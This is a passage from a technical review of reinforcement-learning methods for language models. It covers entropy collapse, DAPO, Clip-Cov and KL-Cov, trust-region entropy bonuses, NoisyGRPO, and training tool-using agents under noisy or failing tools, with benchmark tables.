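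Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and the size of its update. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likelier token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rarer one to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. In training, the tokens with positive advantages are mostly ones that were already likely, so entropy keeps falling.

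A higher sampling temperature produces more varied answers, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it only postpones the collapse. The updates still favour the more likely tokens.

### DAPO's asymmetric clipping and dynamic sampling

DAPO (2025), short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, changes GRPO in several ways. One concerns PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses. With the usual limit of 20%, a useful token with a probability of 0.01 has no incentive to rise above 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The upper limit therefore restrains mostly rare tokens. DAPO keeps separate limits,

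clip(ratio, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high), with ε_high > ε_low,

so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this helped to retain entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason: clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

DAPO also discards prompts whose answers all earn the same reward and samples others until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes this *dynamic sampling* as a remedy for zero gradients. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that it requires the model to write more answers. If every answer is right with probability 0.99, the model has to attempt about 13 prompts for each one DAPO keeps.

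Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tested this kind of filtering on TravelPlanner, in which a model plans trips using six search tools. Their GRPO runs already had a looser upper limit, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of filtering. Filtering raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.1% to 36.9%, but lowered that of a 3-billion model from 48.2% to 45.6% and that of a 7-billion model from 62.8% to 58.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less help with exploration.

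### Restricting only the tokens that cause the collapse

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that are more selective. *Clip-Cov* blocks updates from some high-covariance tokens, and *KL-Cov* penalises departures from the previous policy on such tokens. The table compares them with GRPO and with DAPO's looser upper limit on seven mathematics benchmarks. The scores come from verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the team's training code. The averages are plain means of the seven scores and differ slightly from the printed ones.

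| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Looser upper limit | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both raised the average score, and by more in the larger model. KL-Cov improved results on every benchmark, but Clip-Cov, contrary to the documentation, scored slightly lower than GRPO on the AMC competition problems at both model sizes. The largest gains came on AIME, whose 2024 edition has only 30 problems, so a 15-point gain amounts to four or five more problems solved. The models also trained on mathematics, so the results show better performance on new problems of a familiar kind, not transfer to other subjects.

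### Why a uniform bonus suits a large vocabulary badly

An entropy bonus, the seemingly obvious remedy for entropy collapse, rewards the model for spreading probability over every token, including the thousands that make no sense at that point. Suppose one action earns 1 point more reward than each of the others, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.1. The soft-optimal policy, which maximizes reward plus the bonus, chooses the best action 99.99% of the time when there are four actions but only 13% of the time when there are 150,000, because the tiny probabilities of the other actions add up.

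Entropy coefficients are usually much smaller in language-model training, but so are the differences in value. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a token that ruins the answer lowers the expected reward by only 0.01 points. A coefficient of 0.001 then gives the same 13%.

Length makes this worse. If a share ε of the probability leaks to invalid tokens at each step, and one such token ruins the answer, an answer of T tokens survives with a probability of

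(1 − ε)ᵀ.

At ε = 0.001, this is 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192. Real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, so the formula overstates the damage. Still, Huang and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO at different maximum lengths.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, mild entropy bonuses with coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when answers were limited to 512 tokens. At limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus tested lowered accuracy. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points from the 64.12% reached without a bonus, so training failed almost completely.

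Huang and colleagues' alternative, *Trust Region Entropy* (TRE), rewards entropy only among plausible tokens. One version uses the two most likely tokens, and the other uses the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. If that set contains a single token, the bonus is zero, so the model isn't rewarded for becoming more random where it is already confident. This resembles the argument for LEEP, which ties an agent's randomness to its uncertainty. TRE consistently outperformed both plain PPO and PPO with the standard entropy bonus on MATH, Countdown and a test of helpful and harmless replies. The MATH and Countdown test problems came from the same collections as the training problems.

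### Whether preserving entropy is what helps

Other reviews are also cautious about the standard bonus. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed coefficient isn't enough to prevent collapse. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) warns that results depend heavily on the coefficient and that entropy regularisation tends to make answers longer, which would give a leak more chances to do damage. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without a bonus. It adds that entropy is concentrated in the few tokens where the model plans or changes direction, so applying a bonus to every token is inefficient.

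Researchers can now control entropy more precisely. *STARE* (2026) adjusts the weight of selected tokens, which kept entropy within a target range over thousands of training steps in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) lets the experimenter set a schedule for entropy during training, like the schedule for the learning rate.

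But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on a 3-billion-parameter model and found that higher overall entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training without reaching the best accuracy. Cui and colleagues' formula may therefore describe how one kind of training run develops without predicting which method will perform best. The results also suggest that Clip-Cov's gains need not come from preserving entropy. Entropy averaged over all tokens can't distinguish a model that can produce several correct solutions from one that varies only the wording of a wrong one.

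### Noisy images in NoisyGRPO

Randomness can also enter through the model's input. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyGRPO*, trained models that answer questions about images. For each of four answers to a question, they added a different amount of noise to the image, from none to almost complete static, but they used the clean image to update the model. Selective Noise Injection instead collects data without fresh noise and applies the noise during the update.

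This order creates a mismatch. Suppose the model gives an answer with probability 0.2 when the image is blurred but 0.01 when it is clear. The training data then contain the answer 20 times as often as the clean policy would produce it. GRPO's probability ratio doesn't correct for this, because both of its terms use the clean image. Adding noise to GRPO without further changes lowered the scores.

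Qiu and colleagues therefore combined the reward with a second estimate of an answer's quality, which is higher the less noise the image had. After rescaling both within the group, they calculate

quality = (1 − w) × reward + w × (clearness of the image).

The weight w rises when the rewards in a group vary more. With the paper's settings, it is 0.09 when all the rewards are equal and 0.72 when half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0. A group with equal rewards still produces an update, because some images are clearer than others and a final rescaling enlarges even a small difference. This provides a learning signal where GRPO has none, but if all four answers are wrong, it favours the wrong answer to the clearest image.

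The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. MMStar covers six kinds of reasoning about images, and MME-RealWorld-Lite has questions about real-world scenes. The last column gives the AMBER benchmark's hallucination rate for image descriptions (lower is better).

| Model and training | MMStar | MME-RealWorld-Lite | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 55.4 | 42.1 | 55.7 |
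| 3B, GRPO | 54.5 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| 3B, NoisyGRPO | 58.2 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| 7B, before training | 63.2 | 43.6 | 27.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 62.6 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| 7B, NoisyGRPO | 65.8 | 44.6 | 23.9 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the first two scores at both sizes, while NoisyGRPO raised them. The test questions came from different datasets than the 13,000 training questions, so this is some evidence of transfer, though both sets involved answering questions about images. Qiu and colleagues chose their settings by the MMStar scores, so those scores are optimistic. NoisyGRPO's descriptions also covered slightly less of each image than GRPO's. Since noise alone did harm, the gain depends at least partly on using the noise level to judge the answers.

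### Tools that fail during training

When a model books flights or searches databases, its environment can be unreliable. Wu and colleagues made TravelPlanner's tools return errors at random while they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, then tested it with working tools. Error rates of up to 5% made little difference to the test score, but 10% clearly lowered it. The example plans the model first learned from averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, about 38% of attempts would include at least one error at the 5% rate, and about 62% at the 10% rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that with frequent errors the model completes too few plans to learn from. They didn't test whether the same training helps when tools fail in use.

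Chen and colleagues, who mixed clean and noisy attempts, tested both conditions on benchmarks separate from their artificially generated training tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method beat the same algorithm without noise by an average of 3.8 points in noisy tests and 1.3 points in clean ones across six types of customer-service task. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore appeared only under noise, and the noise in the tests was similar in kind to the noise in training.

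In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on requests with typing errors, tools with duplicate names and misleading tool descriptions. In the test, the first tool call could also return a timeout or another runtime error, a kind of disturbance they had deliberately left out of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's figures.

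| Training | No disturbance | Misleading descriptions | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Clean data | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Half clean, half disturbed | 65.8 | 29.4 | 42.6 |
| All disturbed | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

The model trained on clean data handled runtime errors worse than it had before reinforcement learning, while both models trained with disturbances handled them better. The code and settings were the same, so the difference comes from the data. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a greater tendency to try again. With fully disturbed training, failures in which the model made no further tool call after a runtime error fell from 380 to about 240, though wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

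This is good evidence that training with one kind of disturbance can help with another. But the test contained only 199 basic tasks, each with a single request, and the model was small. The result also doesn't show that randomness itself was responsible, because the disturbed examples may have taught the model to read tool descriptions more carefully.

### Transfer to new domains

Gains are smaller when the whole domain changes. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on retail tasks in which each available tool call had a 40% chance of failing, up to a limit. With random failures alone, the model could be rewarded for a pointless retry that succeeded only because the fault happened to clear. The researchers therefore also fixed in advance whether the original tool would keep working, the model would have to switch to another, or there would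 be no way to proceed.

On 402 new retail tasks with failing tools, training raised the success rate from 20.1% to 26.4%, and performance with working tools hardly changed. The same model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of function calls, but showed no measurable gain on telecom tasks. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

Written advice helped more than training did. The advice consisted of instructions on how to recover from errors and a running record of which recoveries had worked. It raised the retail success rate to 36.9% without any reinforcement learning, and to 40.8% when combined with the trained model. The model also had this advice during reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the failures from that of the advice.

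Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on unchanging tools performed worse when the tools, their feedback or the domain changed, as did a model trained by imitating examples. As a remedy, Lv and colleagues added disturbances only to the imitation-trained model's examples, so they didn't test whether disturbances would also help reinforcement learning.

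Even without added noise, training that improves a model on familiar tasks may not help it on others. Wu and colleagues also tested their TravelPlanner models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search tool. The 7-billion-parameter model that did best at travel planning succeeded on 62.8% of the travel tasks but averaged 36.7% on the questions, down from 41.9% before reinforcement learning. Another model, trained with a reward that gave less credit for partly correct plans, succeeded on 58.9% of the travel tasks and scored 42.9% on the questions. Wu and colleagues reported the effect of tool failures only for travel planning.
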